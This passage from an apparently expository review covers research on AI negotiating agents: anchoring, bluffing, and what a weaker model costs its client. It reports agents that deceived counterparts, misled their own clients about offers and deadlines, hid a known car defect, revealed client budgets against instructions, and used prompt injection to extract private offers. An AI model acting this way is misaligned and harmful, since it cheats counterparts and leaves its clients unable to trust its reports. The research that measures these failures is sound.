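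Shah and colleagues interpret the low anchor as a failure to assert value, which seems strange because the buyer wins nearly everything. The low anchor may not reflect bargaining skill either. The paper includes the buyer's instructions for some later versions of the game, and they give $225,000 as the target price. If the main experiment used similar wording, the models were repeating a number from their instructions. Shah and colleagues call d the initial offer, but it is the center of a fitted curve, so these figures are not a direct record of opening bids.

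The later versions changed one or both sides' bargaining power, for instance by making the seller desperate to sell in a recession. When the prompt included details of the house and recent local sales, the median deal in all six versions was $225,000 with GPT-4o-mini and at least $233,800 with GPT-4.1-nano. A desperate seller would have done very well with GPT-4.1-nano and badly with GPT-4o-mini, and her desperation would have had little effect on the price.

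Knowing the other side's priorities doesn't reliably get a negotiator a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of the open model Qwen3-235B negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and color. Each agent had its own private priorities, and in some conditions one or both also received a ranked list of the other's. The agents interpreted these lists early and mostly correctly in their reasoning. Each agent's deal was scored on a scale where 1 is that agent's ideal. When only the seller had a list, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719.

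The researchers looked for the cause in each new offer, using two measures. The first adds up how far the offer moved towards what the agent believed the other side wanted. The second, own gain, averages how far it moved towards the agent's own top priorities. A good trader scores above zero on both, for example by agreeing to faster delivery in return for a higher price. When these agents made a concession, their own gain was usually near or below zero. Sellers that gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as sellers that didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

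In 123 deals for a sedan, the final price depended strongly on the first price anyone proposed and only weakly on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues show this in a plot but give no coefficient, and they did not assign the opening prices at random, so the result suggests anchoring but does not prove it. They also told the agents that making a deal was important and included a sample offer of about $35,000 in the instructions, either of which could have influenced the results. Still, the grocery bargains run by Miceli-Barone and colleagues fit the same pattern, since the agents that knew less opened more aggressively and did better.

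Training can change a model's opening offers. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a buyer agent for its share of the surplus. Before training, the agent opened close to the most it could pay. Within about 12 training steps it had learned to open very low, but for the next eight or so its negotiations often deadlocked because it couldn't justify such offers. It then learned to argue for them. A firm that bargains thousands of times a month can afford this training, while a shopper's ordinary assistant may still open near the top of her budget.

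### Which defences work, and for whom

The best-supported defence for people is to think about the other side's limits before answering. In Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments, the advantage of moving first disappeared when the person receiving the offer thought about the other side's alternatives or reservation price, or focused on their own target. The car buyer would ask herself what a dealer would pay for the car and answer with that figure in mind instead of the $12,000. A shopper who doesn't know a retailer's minimum can still set her own target before she opens the chat.

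She could also make the first offer. Columbia Business School describes research by Galinsky and others in which moving first helped even negotiators in a much weaker position. But someone who doesn't know the market may offer $9,200 for a car that the seller was about to list at $9,000. In shops, the price tag is usually the first offer. The benefit for agents is uncertain. In the camera experiment, two of the Gemini models paid about $10 and $21 less when they opened than when the seller opened at $520, but the third paid about $10 more.

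It is easy to warn a model about high opening offers, but the effect depends on the model. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over 161 items from real online listings. They told seller agents to open above their target price and, in one condition, told the buyer agents about this tactic. The table shows how much worse buyers did than when the seller had no such instruction, as a fraction of the gap between the buyer's target and an assumed maximum price.

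| Buyer model | Loss without a warning | Loss with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ and o1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning helped o1 only when combined with the warning. In one example, a warned GPT-4o agreed to pay $2,400 for an apartment, while a warned o1 got it for $1,950. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

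People may benefit less from such a warning. Takenami and colleagues cite Palm and Andersson's 2021 study of appraisals, in which knowing about anchoring did not weaken its effect. Shen and Jin had more success with a message that cast doubt on the algorithm rather than on the participant's own judgment. A retailer has little reason to show that message, so it would have to come from the shopper's own assistant or a regulator.

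A client also can't rely on her agent to detect that it has overpaid. After each bargain, Takenami and colleagues had the agents fill in a satisfaction questionnaire designed for people. In 32 of 50 cases they examined closely, GPT-4o gave more positive answers as the buyer when the opening offer was high, although it had paid more. A large discount from an inflated price looks like a success, and shoppers make the same mistake in sales. The agent's report to its client would be more useful if it compared the final price with what similar items sold for and left out the size of the discount.

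None of these studies tested a defence on people bargaining with a language model for real money. A shop's chat window would be a good place to try one, by asking half of the customers to write down their target price before the agent makes an offer.

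## False claims, bluffs and misplaced trust

A high opening price can raise what a buyer pays even if she doubts everything the seller says, but a false claim works only if she believes it. The damage from false claims therefore depends on her credulity, meaning how far she accepts claims she cannot check.

### Lies, half-truths, silence and sales talk

Suppose the used car has a failing transmission and the seller knows it. "The transmission has never given me any trouble" is a lie about a fact. "I had the transmission serviced in March" is a misleading truth if the mechanic warned her then that it wouldn't last the year. "I'd rather not say how low I'd go" is silence about her lowest price. "You won't find a nicer little car" is ordinary sales talk, which most buyers ignore because nobody can check it.

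A bluff is a lie about the speaker's own limit, such as "I can't take less than $9,500" from someone who would take $8,000. Bluffers often support the lie by inventing an alternative, such as "a dealer offered me $9,500 this morning". Shah and colleagues found that some models, o4-mini most of all, invented such alternatives when they haggled over a house.

A lie about the car can do more damage than a bluff about the seller's limit. If the transmission needs a $3,000 repair, a buyer who would pay $10,000 for a sound car should pay no more than $7,000 for this one. If she believes the transmission is fine and pays $9,000, she ends up $2,000 worse off than if she had walked away. If the car is sound and she pays $9,500 because she believes the bluff, she still gains $500, though she could have gained more. Silence about the transmission can hurt her as much as a lie, while silence about the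 seller's limit doesn't distort her estimate of the car's value.

Bluffs work best on people with few alternatives. Suppose a buyer who would pay up to $10,000 for a car can either pay the seller's price of $9,500 or hold out for $9,000. If she holds out and the seller is telling the truth, she loses the car. Paying gains her $500, while holding out gains her $1,000 if the seller is bluffing and nothing otherwise, so holding out makes sense if she thinks a bluff is more likely than not. A buyer who will lose her job without a car would pay up to $12,000. She gains $2,500 by paying and at most $3,000 by holding out, so she should hold out only if she is at least 83% sure that the seller is bluffing. A buyer who needs the car more can therefore give in to a bluff that an equally skeptical buyer would resist.

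A buyer can often hold out for a day and still come back and pay the $9,500, but an invented deadline or rival buyer makes her afraid to wait.

### False claims by recent models

Researchers found most of these tactics in 2026 by having models bargain with each other. In the simulated sale in *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), no seller model disclosed a known transmission fault when the fault threatened its negotiating goal.

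Bluffs can also backfire. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller. The seller lowered its price from 45 to 34, and the buyer offered at most 26. The seller falsely claimed that 26 was below its production cost and ended the talks, so both sides lost a profitable deal. This is weak evidence of cunning, because in other bargains the same model tried to accept offers that would have lost it money.

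Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations, including sales of a used car and a bicycle, with eight recent models. In one version, the agent had only written instructions about what its client wanted. In the other, it could consult a client, played by another model, during the negotiation. A judge model searched the transcripts for misconduct. One agent threatened to turn to other buyers when there were none. Another told its counterpart that it had just raised its offer by $1,000, when the offer had gone from $10,800 to $11,000.

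Misconduct towards the counterpart roughly doubled when a client was present. Those clients also earned 13.7% more on average, but the false claims don't seem to be the reason, because agents that made more of them did not earn more. When the client sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared but the misconduct continued.

Some of these false statements were probably mistakes rather than tactics, but believing one costs the counterpart the same amount either way. The agents also misled their own clients in 14.3% of the games. One told its client that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the client objected within two minutes, though the game had no time limit. A person who hires an agent because she can't judge a seller's claims may also be unable to judge the agent's.

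### Misleading agents that got the worse price

The most detailed results on honesty and credulity come from the grocery negotiations run by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, in which the better-informed agent got the smaller share. Each trial set the seller's minimum price and the buyer's maximum at random. For a kilogram of rice, the minimum was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the maximum between $2.10 and $3.00, so there was always a price both could accept. The agents made simultaneous offers, each with a message, and both got nothing if their offers never crossed.

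The agents negotiated under four information conditions: both knew both limits, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's limit still knew the range it came from. Each of the five models played 80 trials per condition, for 1,600 in all.

GPT-5.2 then scored the agents from 0 to 4 on honesty and credulity, using the transcripts and the agents' true limits. For honesty, 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true claims, 2 meant withholding information without lying, 3 meant openness while still pursuing one's own interest, and 4 meant helping the other side even at one's own expense. For credulity, 0 meant strong distrust, 2 meant weighing claims critically, and 4 meant complete trust. The honesty score covered only what agents said about their own limits, so it doesn't show whether they would lie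 about a faulty product. It also describes the agents' text, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues warn against inferring intentions from that text.

The first three columns of figures cover trials in which only the seller knew both limits, and the last three cover trials in which only the buyer did.

| Model | Seller's honesty | Buyer's credulity | Buyer's surplus share | Buyer's honesty | Seller's credulity | Seller's surplus share |
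|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 2.58 | 70% | 1.02 | 2.59 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 2.28 | 69% | 1.01 | 2.61 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 66% | 1.16 | 2.35 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 59% | 1.26 | 2.51 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 2.48 | 58% | 1.23 | 2.69 | 64% |

The informed agents usually misled their counterparts without quite lying. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller, whose limit was $1.29, presented $1.95 as a fair price. Some agents made false claims. In a trial where each side knew only its own limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller misstated its cost twice and claimed a minimum about a dollar above its real one. The uninformed agents were somewhat trusting but still got the better price with every model.

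The credulity scores are less reliable than the honesty scores. A second judge model also scored the informed agents well below 2 for honesty, but it rated three models as critical or slightly skeptical when they played the uninformed buyer. By both judges' scores, the messages were misleading and the agents that sent them did worse.

### Why the misleading claims didn't pay

The offers explain most of this. Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured each offer as a fraction of the surplus, so their averages can be applied to the used car, where the limits are $8,000 and $10,000.

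| | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's first offer | $8,240 | $7,420 |
| Seller's first offer | $9,760 | $9,640 |
| Buyer's last offer | $8,960 | $8,720 |
| Seller's last offer | $8,900 | $8,640 |
| Price at the midpoint | $8,930 | $8,680 |

The uninformed buyer doesn't know that the seller's minimum is $8,000, so its first offer is far below that. It then makes larger concessions than an informed buyer would, but it starts so low that the final price is still $240 lower. The seller knows that a deal is possible and keeps conceding until it gets one. The buyer's ignorance works like a commitment to a tough position. Miceli-Barone and colleagues point out that in 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described weakness as a source of strength in bargaining.

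Talking may even have hurt the informed seller. When the researchers removed the messages and let two copies of GPT-5.2 exchange only prices, the uninformed buyer lost about half of its advantage. That would raise the car's price from about $8,640 to $8,810. When the buyer was the informed one, removing the messages made little difference.

A person who knows less than a firm's agent shouldn't expect to do as well as the uninformed models did. The researchers told those models the range in which the other side's limit could fall, and any price in that range was profitable for them, so they could open boldly at little risk. A car buyer isn't given such a range and may take the seller's claimed minimum as her starting point. If she opens at $9,500, the seller's agent never has to make the concessions that helped the uninformed models.

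The firm can also remove the softness that cost the informed agents money. Training for profit made a small model tougher and less honest, though that model showed no reversal even before training. The five models that did show it bargained only against copies of themselves, so shared habits may explain some of the effect. The unusual rule of simultaneous offers may matter less, since a few preliminary trials with alternating offers gave similar results.

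### Warmth, dominance and extracted secrets

A designer can get an agent to exploit the information it has just by writing better instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues invited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents, and ran 180,098 negotiations between the 451 resulting agents. In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

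One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for another model in an ordinary message. It got its counterparts to disclose offers they had meant to keep private, then questioned any later proposal that was less generous than those offers. The informed agents in the grocery bargains had better information but did worse, because nobody had told them how to use it.

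The counterparts rated the experience badly, which put the agent in the bottom 12% of the field on this measure. Walsh explains in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that people would probably recognize such a request as inappropriate. But a person who sends an agent to bargain for her isn't there to notice the request. If her agent discloses that she would pay $10,000, she sees only a price close to $10,000.

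An agent can also be too suspicious. If it treats every stated minimum as a bluff, it will lose deals with sellers who are telling the truth. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been considering how suspicious its agents should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

In the competition, GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs, and dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own. When failed negotiations were included, warm agents earned more and left their counterparts more satisfied by closing more deals. In the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points. Dominant agents won better terms when they reached a deal, but reached one less often.

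How often an agent closes a deal can easily matter more than the terms it gets. A hypothetical agent that gets 45% of the surplus and closes 95% of its bargains averages about 43%, while one that gets 55% but closes only 70% averages less than 39%. Warmth was not randomly assigned, however, so people who wrote warm prompts may simply have written better prompts in other ways.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents regularly walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned from listening to extract as much value as possible. It did well on every measure, including how its counterparts felt about the negotiation. Therapist 2.0 is the more worrying of the two for an outmatched person, because it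 needn't say anything false and the person may leave pleased with a bad price.

All of these negotiations were between agents. A follow-up article, *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026), proposes setting an agent's warmth and dominance precisely and testing the combinations on people as well as on other agents. It describes the evidence as mixed on whether people respond to an AI's warmth as they would to a person's. Findings conflict even for negotiations between people. The article cites one study in which warmth led to worse results in bargaining over price, and another in which displays of positive emotion closed more deals and won concessions.

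They also cite an experiment by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. Jared Curhan, who worked on the competition, similarly says in Walsh's article that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side behaves. Ruthless agents did badly in the competition because their counterparts could leave, which a small supplier with one big customer can't do.

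### Pleading poverty

Older models also gave way to appeals for sympathy. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games that later researchers have often used. The paper tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude 2 on trading resources, splitting $100, and buying an object that cost the seller 40 units of play money and was worth 60 to the buyer.

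In some games the researchers told one agent to act desperate. One GPT-4 buyer wrote in its private reasoning that it would show desperation to get a better deal, then told the seller that it badly needed the object, had very little money and would be forever grateful for a price of 45. Pretending to be desperate raised an agent's payoff by 20% against a standard GPT-4. Insults and aggression could also help.

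These models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how a current one would respond. But whatever the model, a firm that makes its agent ignore all hard-luck stories because some are invented also denies the discount to customers who really can't afford the price.

### Do people notice?

There is very little evidence on whether people detect a negotiating agent's false claims or what they lose by believing them. No study published in 2026 appears to have measured either in a negotiation over real money.

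The closest evidence comes from shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a large preregistered experiment in which a conversational AI steered shoppers towards promoted products. Only 22.3% of the people it tried to persuade said they had noticed any bias, and accuracy in detecting the persuasion was 17.9%. Explicit warnings and product labels raised accuracy to 35.1%, so nearly two in three people still couldn't say which products the AI had promoted.

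People might do better in a negotiation than with a shopping assistant, because most buyers expect a seller to exaggerate, while many shoppers probably expect an assistant to be neutral. But even a wary buyer can't tell from the seller's message whether $9,500 is the real minimum.

Two papers examine deception by language models in games rather than negotiations. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), models played Mafia, a party game in which a secret minority has to lie to survive. The lying models were harder to identify from the transcripts than human liars. However, Mafia players expect lies and can compare several people, unlike a customer in a private chat with a shop. *RogueAI* (2026) introduces a game in which a person questions two models and tries to work out which one has instructions to deceive. Its three ready-made scenarios involve an email breach, stolen credentials and a superhero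 conflict, but someone could write another about a used-car sale.

Tests with simulated victims can't show how often models would deceive real people. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) examined whether models would run an online marketplace scam by taking an advance payment for a patio set. The buyers were also models, and the paper calls them "persuadable by design" and warns against comparing its success rates with those of real people. Each model played both seller and buyer, so a low success rate could reflect either its reluctance to scam as the seller or its suspicion as the buyer.

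*Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field trial of sales agents on commercial websites, shows how researchers could collect better evidence. The researchers prohibited two AI agents from using false urgency, false scarcity and invented discounts. Human auditors then read thousands of conversations with real visitors, without knowing which seller had produced them, and marked every unsupported claim. The researchers would pause an agent on a site if it made unauthorized offers in more than 0.1% of conversations. An audit like this can count false claims, but to find out what they cost customers, researchers would also have to compare the prices paid by people who heard them and people who didn't.

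## When a stronger agent faces a weaker one

A buyer who can't tell whether $9,500 is the seller's real minimum might use an agent to find out, and the seller might then use a better one. Researchers can fairly easily measure how much the difference between the two agents costs the buyer by repeating the same negotiation with a different model on one side.

### The same goods, sold four times

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long marketplace for the company's San Francisco staff in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees took part, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee's answers went into their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, and nobody could approve or stop a deal.

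Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know that the runs differed. Only one run, which used Opus for everyone, was real. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants met afterward to exchange the goods, which included snowboards and ping-pong balls.

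Random assignment is the main strength of this design. Outside an experiment, people who pay for the best model are probably richer and better informed, so they might get better deals with any agent.

### What the better model was worth

In the most striking example, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. The opening price probably explains much of the gap for the ruby. Opus asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down.

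Most differences were much smaller. Anthropic estimated the average difference by comparing prices for the same item across runs, using the 161 items that sold at least twice. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The mean price was $20.05, so the weaker model cost its client roughly an eighth of the price, whether buying or selling.

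Anthropic also gives average prices that aren't matched by item. When an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, the average was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Haiku buyers overpaid for the same item, because a raw average also depends on which items people bought. If every bike costs $60 and every book $5, someone who buys two bikes and a book pays $41.67 on average, and someone who buys one bike and two books pays $23.33, although neither got a better price. Haiku buyers may likewise have bought more expensive goods, so the $2.45 is the better measure of what their agent cost them.

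The same-item figures are rough. The $2.68 estimate for sellers is statistically compatible with a true value from about 30 cents to about $5. Anthropic also points out that completed deals are not a random sample. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the estimates include that skill and overstate how well it haggled, though its client gets the extra money either way.

A seller who loses an eighth of the price can lose a much larger share of the surplus. Suppose a bike's owner would accept as little as $30 and the buyer would pay up to $70, which leaves a surplus of $40. The owner gets 88% of that surplus at a price of $65 but only 20% at $38.

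The weaker agents also closed fewer deals. Opus clients completed about two more each than Haiku clients, a large difference given that the average participant in the real run took part in about 5.4 deals, sales and purchases combined. Someone with that many deals, half of them sales, would have lost about $14 on prices by having Haiku for all of them. The missed deals may have cost more, depending on how much the client stood to gain from each.

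### Losing without noticing

Before revealing which run was real, Anthropic asked participants, who had seen the results of all four runs, to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7. A 4 meant the deal was fair to both sides, and a 1 or 7 meant it was unfair to one of them. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus clients were more satisfied with their deals by about 0.2 points out of 7, but a difference that small could easily be chance. A real client sees only one result, so they have even less information for judging their deal.

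Twenty-eight participants had Haiku in one of the mixed runs and Opus in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each run, 17 placed their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people often didn't perceive a better experience with the better model, but 28 people are too few to show this reliably. If they had all been guessing, a split at least this uneven would have come up about a third of the time. But even if 60% of people really do prefer the Opus result, a sample of this size would reach the 20 needed for significance on the usual statistical test only about one time in seven.

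The fairness ratings are more direct evidence of whether people noticed, but an average of 4 can hide complaints. If one end of the scale meant unfair to the buyer and the other meant unfair to the seller, clients whose Haiku agents overpaid and clients whose Haiku agents sold too cheaply would answer on opposite sides of 4, and their answers would cancel out.

A stronger reason to expect losers not to notice is that each person makes too few deals to detect the loss. Anthropic needed 782 transactions, many of them for the same items, to detect a gap of around $2.50, and the estimate is still imprecise. A person who makes five deals, each for a different item, can't find such a loss in her own records, because she would have to know what another agent would have got for the same bike on the same day. Her agent's messages would look reasonable to her too. A platform that handles thousands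 of trades could work out the difference.

Competition between agents also weakens when clients can't tell a good agent from a poor one. In Anthropic's survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for a service like this one, but clients have little reason to pay extra for quality they can't detect, and vendors have little reason to provide it, unless somebody tests or certifies agents and publishes the results.

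### Tough instructions and good information

A client with a weaker model might hope to compensate by telling her agent to bargain harder. One participant in Project Deal told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted colleagues to think of him as nice. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1, which may be due to chance. Aggressive sellers were not measurably more likely to sell. Aggressive buyers, if anything, paid 56 cents more than other buyers.

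Participants chose their own instructions, so this comparison is weaker than the one between models. The finding that asking for toughness didn't help clients in this market also seems to conflict with earlier results. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, how people wrote their prompts mattered a great deal, and in Herold's experiments a buyer's chatbot that was told to compete got bigger discounts from human suppliers. Perhaps a request to lowball adds little because it includes no strategy, whereas the competition's entrants wrote out whole strategies. An agent in an open market can also respond to an insulting offer by trading with someone else, which Herold's suppliers could not do.

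Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) is a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away. They chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, then sent an agent to swap books with other people's agents. Each participant also ranked ten books, so the researchers could score an agent against its client's preferences instead of asking whether the client was happy.

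After a five-minute conversation, a typical agent's ranking of ten books matched its client's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It is still weak grounds for letting an agent trade without asking again, because when choosing between two books, the agent would pick the one its client liked less about four times in ten.

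The agents traded well with the information they had, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their clients. In Project Deal, the same problem led an agent to buy its client the exact snowboard he already owned. A stronger model can haggle better, but the client still has to tell it what he already has.

Anthropic then ran every trading floor again dozens of times, changing the models and the instructions. The model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the survey of aggressive clients in Project Deal, because the researchers themselves varied the instructions. It suggests that a client who is stuck with a weaker agent should spend her time telling it what she wants and what she already owns, and spend little on its negotiating manner.

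### When both sides know the list price

In both of Anthropic's markets, colleagues traded second-hand goods with each other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) set up something closer to a consumer buying from a shop. They collected 100 real products, from electronic devices to cars and houses, with their actual retail prices, and had GPT-4o estimate what each had cost the seller. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the cost. The buyer had a budget and made the first offer, and the two could then bargain for up to 30 rounds.

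Nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, played both roles against each other and against themselves. To measure the capability gap in money, the researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak. They compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal in every pairing.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount off retail | Average price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
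| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 7.6% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

When both agents were strong, they settled only 6.1% below retail. A buyer using GPT-3.5 overpaid by 2%, losing half of the discount that a better agent would have got her.

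Weak sellers' profits also fall by a larger percentage than their prices. Zhu and colleagues write that weak sellers earned 9.5% less on average, but this figure is the drop in price, and a seller's costs don't fall with it. Suppose a dealer bought a used car for $8,000 and would normally sell it for $9,400. A 9.5% drop in price, to about $8,507, would cut the dealer's profit from $1,400 to $507, or by almost two thirds.

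Across the whole experiment, the seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the discounts won by the best and worst buyer models differed by only 2.6 percentage points, but when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the choice of seller model changed the discount by up to 14.9 points. In Project Deal, by contrast, a weak buyer and a weak seller lost about the same amount.

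The retail price may explain the difference. It gives even a weak buyer's agent an upper limit, and a strong seller who already sells close to that limit can't gain much more. A weak seller can give away everything between the retail price and the cost. If so, shoppers with cheap agents have some protection, but only while firms publish their prices instead of quoting a new one to each customer's agent.

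### Overspending and other errors

Some agents lost money in simpler ways. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices above its client's budget in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3%. As sellers, the same two models accepted prices below cost in 7.9% and 5.8% of cases. Models exceeded a budget only when it was below the retail price, so all the overspending fell on the clients with the least to spend.

Strong negotiators did not always stay within budget. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator of the nine models, but it exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the cheap GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini closed relatively few deals, so it had fewer chances to overspend.

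When clients had a budget 20% above retail, some buyer's agents paid more than the list price. In the conversations Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked early on how much the buyer could spend. The buyer's agent revealed the budget, despite instructions to keep it private unless disclosure was necessary, and the seller then made offers close to that amount. The DeepSeek models and OpenAI's three newest models in the test never overpaid in this way.

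Agents also haggled less when they had more to spend. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. This is partly because an agent with a very small budget can only stay within it by getting a deep discount. But agents with budgets at or above the retail price didn't need a discount, and they tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it was within budget. A car buyer willing to pay up to $10,000 might therefore do better to tell her agent that her limit is $9,200, though the agent might then walk away from a seller who can't go below $9,500.

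At the other extreme, some weak buyers with small budgets kept bargaining for too long. Qwen2.5-7B in particular often asked for reductions until the 30 rounds ran out, even after the seller had stated its final price.

A few lines of ordinary code could prevent the worst of these errors by comparing the agreed price with the client's budget before payment. The same check would not help a client whose agent pays $9,400 when it could have paid $9,000, because both prices are within her budget.

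### A strong buyer can be a weak seller

Gross errors are easier to tell apart from hard bargaining in the wholesale negotiations that Liang and Xu ran with nine newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Baseline models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and 0% for flagship models. Flagship models also achieved 98.9% of the largest possible joint gain, compared with 91.0% for baseline models.

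The split of that gain depended more on which company had made the model than on the model's tier. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The pattern held when flagship models from different companies bargained with each other. Google's flagship took 67% of the surplus as a buyer and kept 48% as a seller. Qwen's flagship kept only 27% as a seller, the worst result of any.

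A small manufacturer that chose the Qwen flagship to sell its goods because of its high scores on general tests would be using a model that is bad at selling. A large buyer can find this out by running thousands of trial negotiations. The manufacturer probably can't, and it could not have learned this from Project Deal, because both models in that experiment came from the same company.

Within one company's range, the better model usually does better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%, a difference of $54 on the used car's $2,000 surplus. Across the model families, swapping the roles of the stronger and weaker model moved the split by roughly 17 percentage points. Swapping roles is a much bigger change than upgrading only the buyer, since it replaces a weak buyer facing a strong seller with a strong buyer facing a weak seller.

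The bargaining format could matter more than the model. When Liang and Xu let the agents exchange only numbers, the buyer's share with GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, a much larger gain than from switching from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2. The same restriction moved the split towards the seller with Google's mid-tier and flagship models, so it does not help weak buyers in general.

Among the factors the researchers deliberately changed in these experiments, the two sides' stated patience had the largest effect, explaining 90% of the variation in how they divided the surplus. In Rubinstein's model, patience depends on the bargainers' actual circumstances, such as whether the rent is due on Friday, but an agent's patience is set by its instructions. A firm that urgently needs a deal can therefore tell its agent to bargain as though delay did it no harm.

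This qualifies Anthropic's finding that instructions matter less than the model. Telling an agent to be aggressive may have little effect, while changing how costly it believes delay to be can have a large one. But both agents in the wholesale game knew each other's patience for certain, whereas a shop's agent may not believe a shopper's agent that says it is in no hurry. Telling an agent that delay costs little also would not change the real cost of waiting. The negotiations in Liang and Xu's study lasted about three rounds instead of the 1.25 that theory predicts. They estimate that these delays would have used up between 21% and 34% of the possible gain if time had cost what the rules of the game assumed.

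### Will better cheap models close the gap?

Cheap models have improved quickly, and losses from basic errors should shrink as they continue to improve. An agent that reliably compares a price with its budget can do so against any opponent. The mid-tier models in the wholesale game almost never signed a loss-making contract, while Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, regularly broke its client's limits when buying consumer goods. These results fit the expectation, but the two games differ too much to establish a trend.

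Buyers and sellers compete over the surplus, so each side's share depends on how much both agents improve. Zhu and colleagues tested six versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger versions got better deals, both against each other and against a fixed opponent, DeepSeek-R1. A shopper who upgrades her agent can therefore expect to gain against a shop that doesn't, but she may lose that gain if the shop upgrades too.

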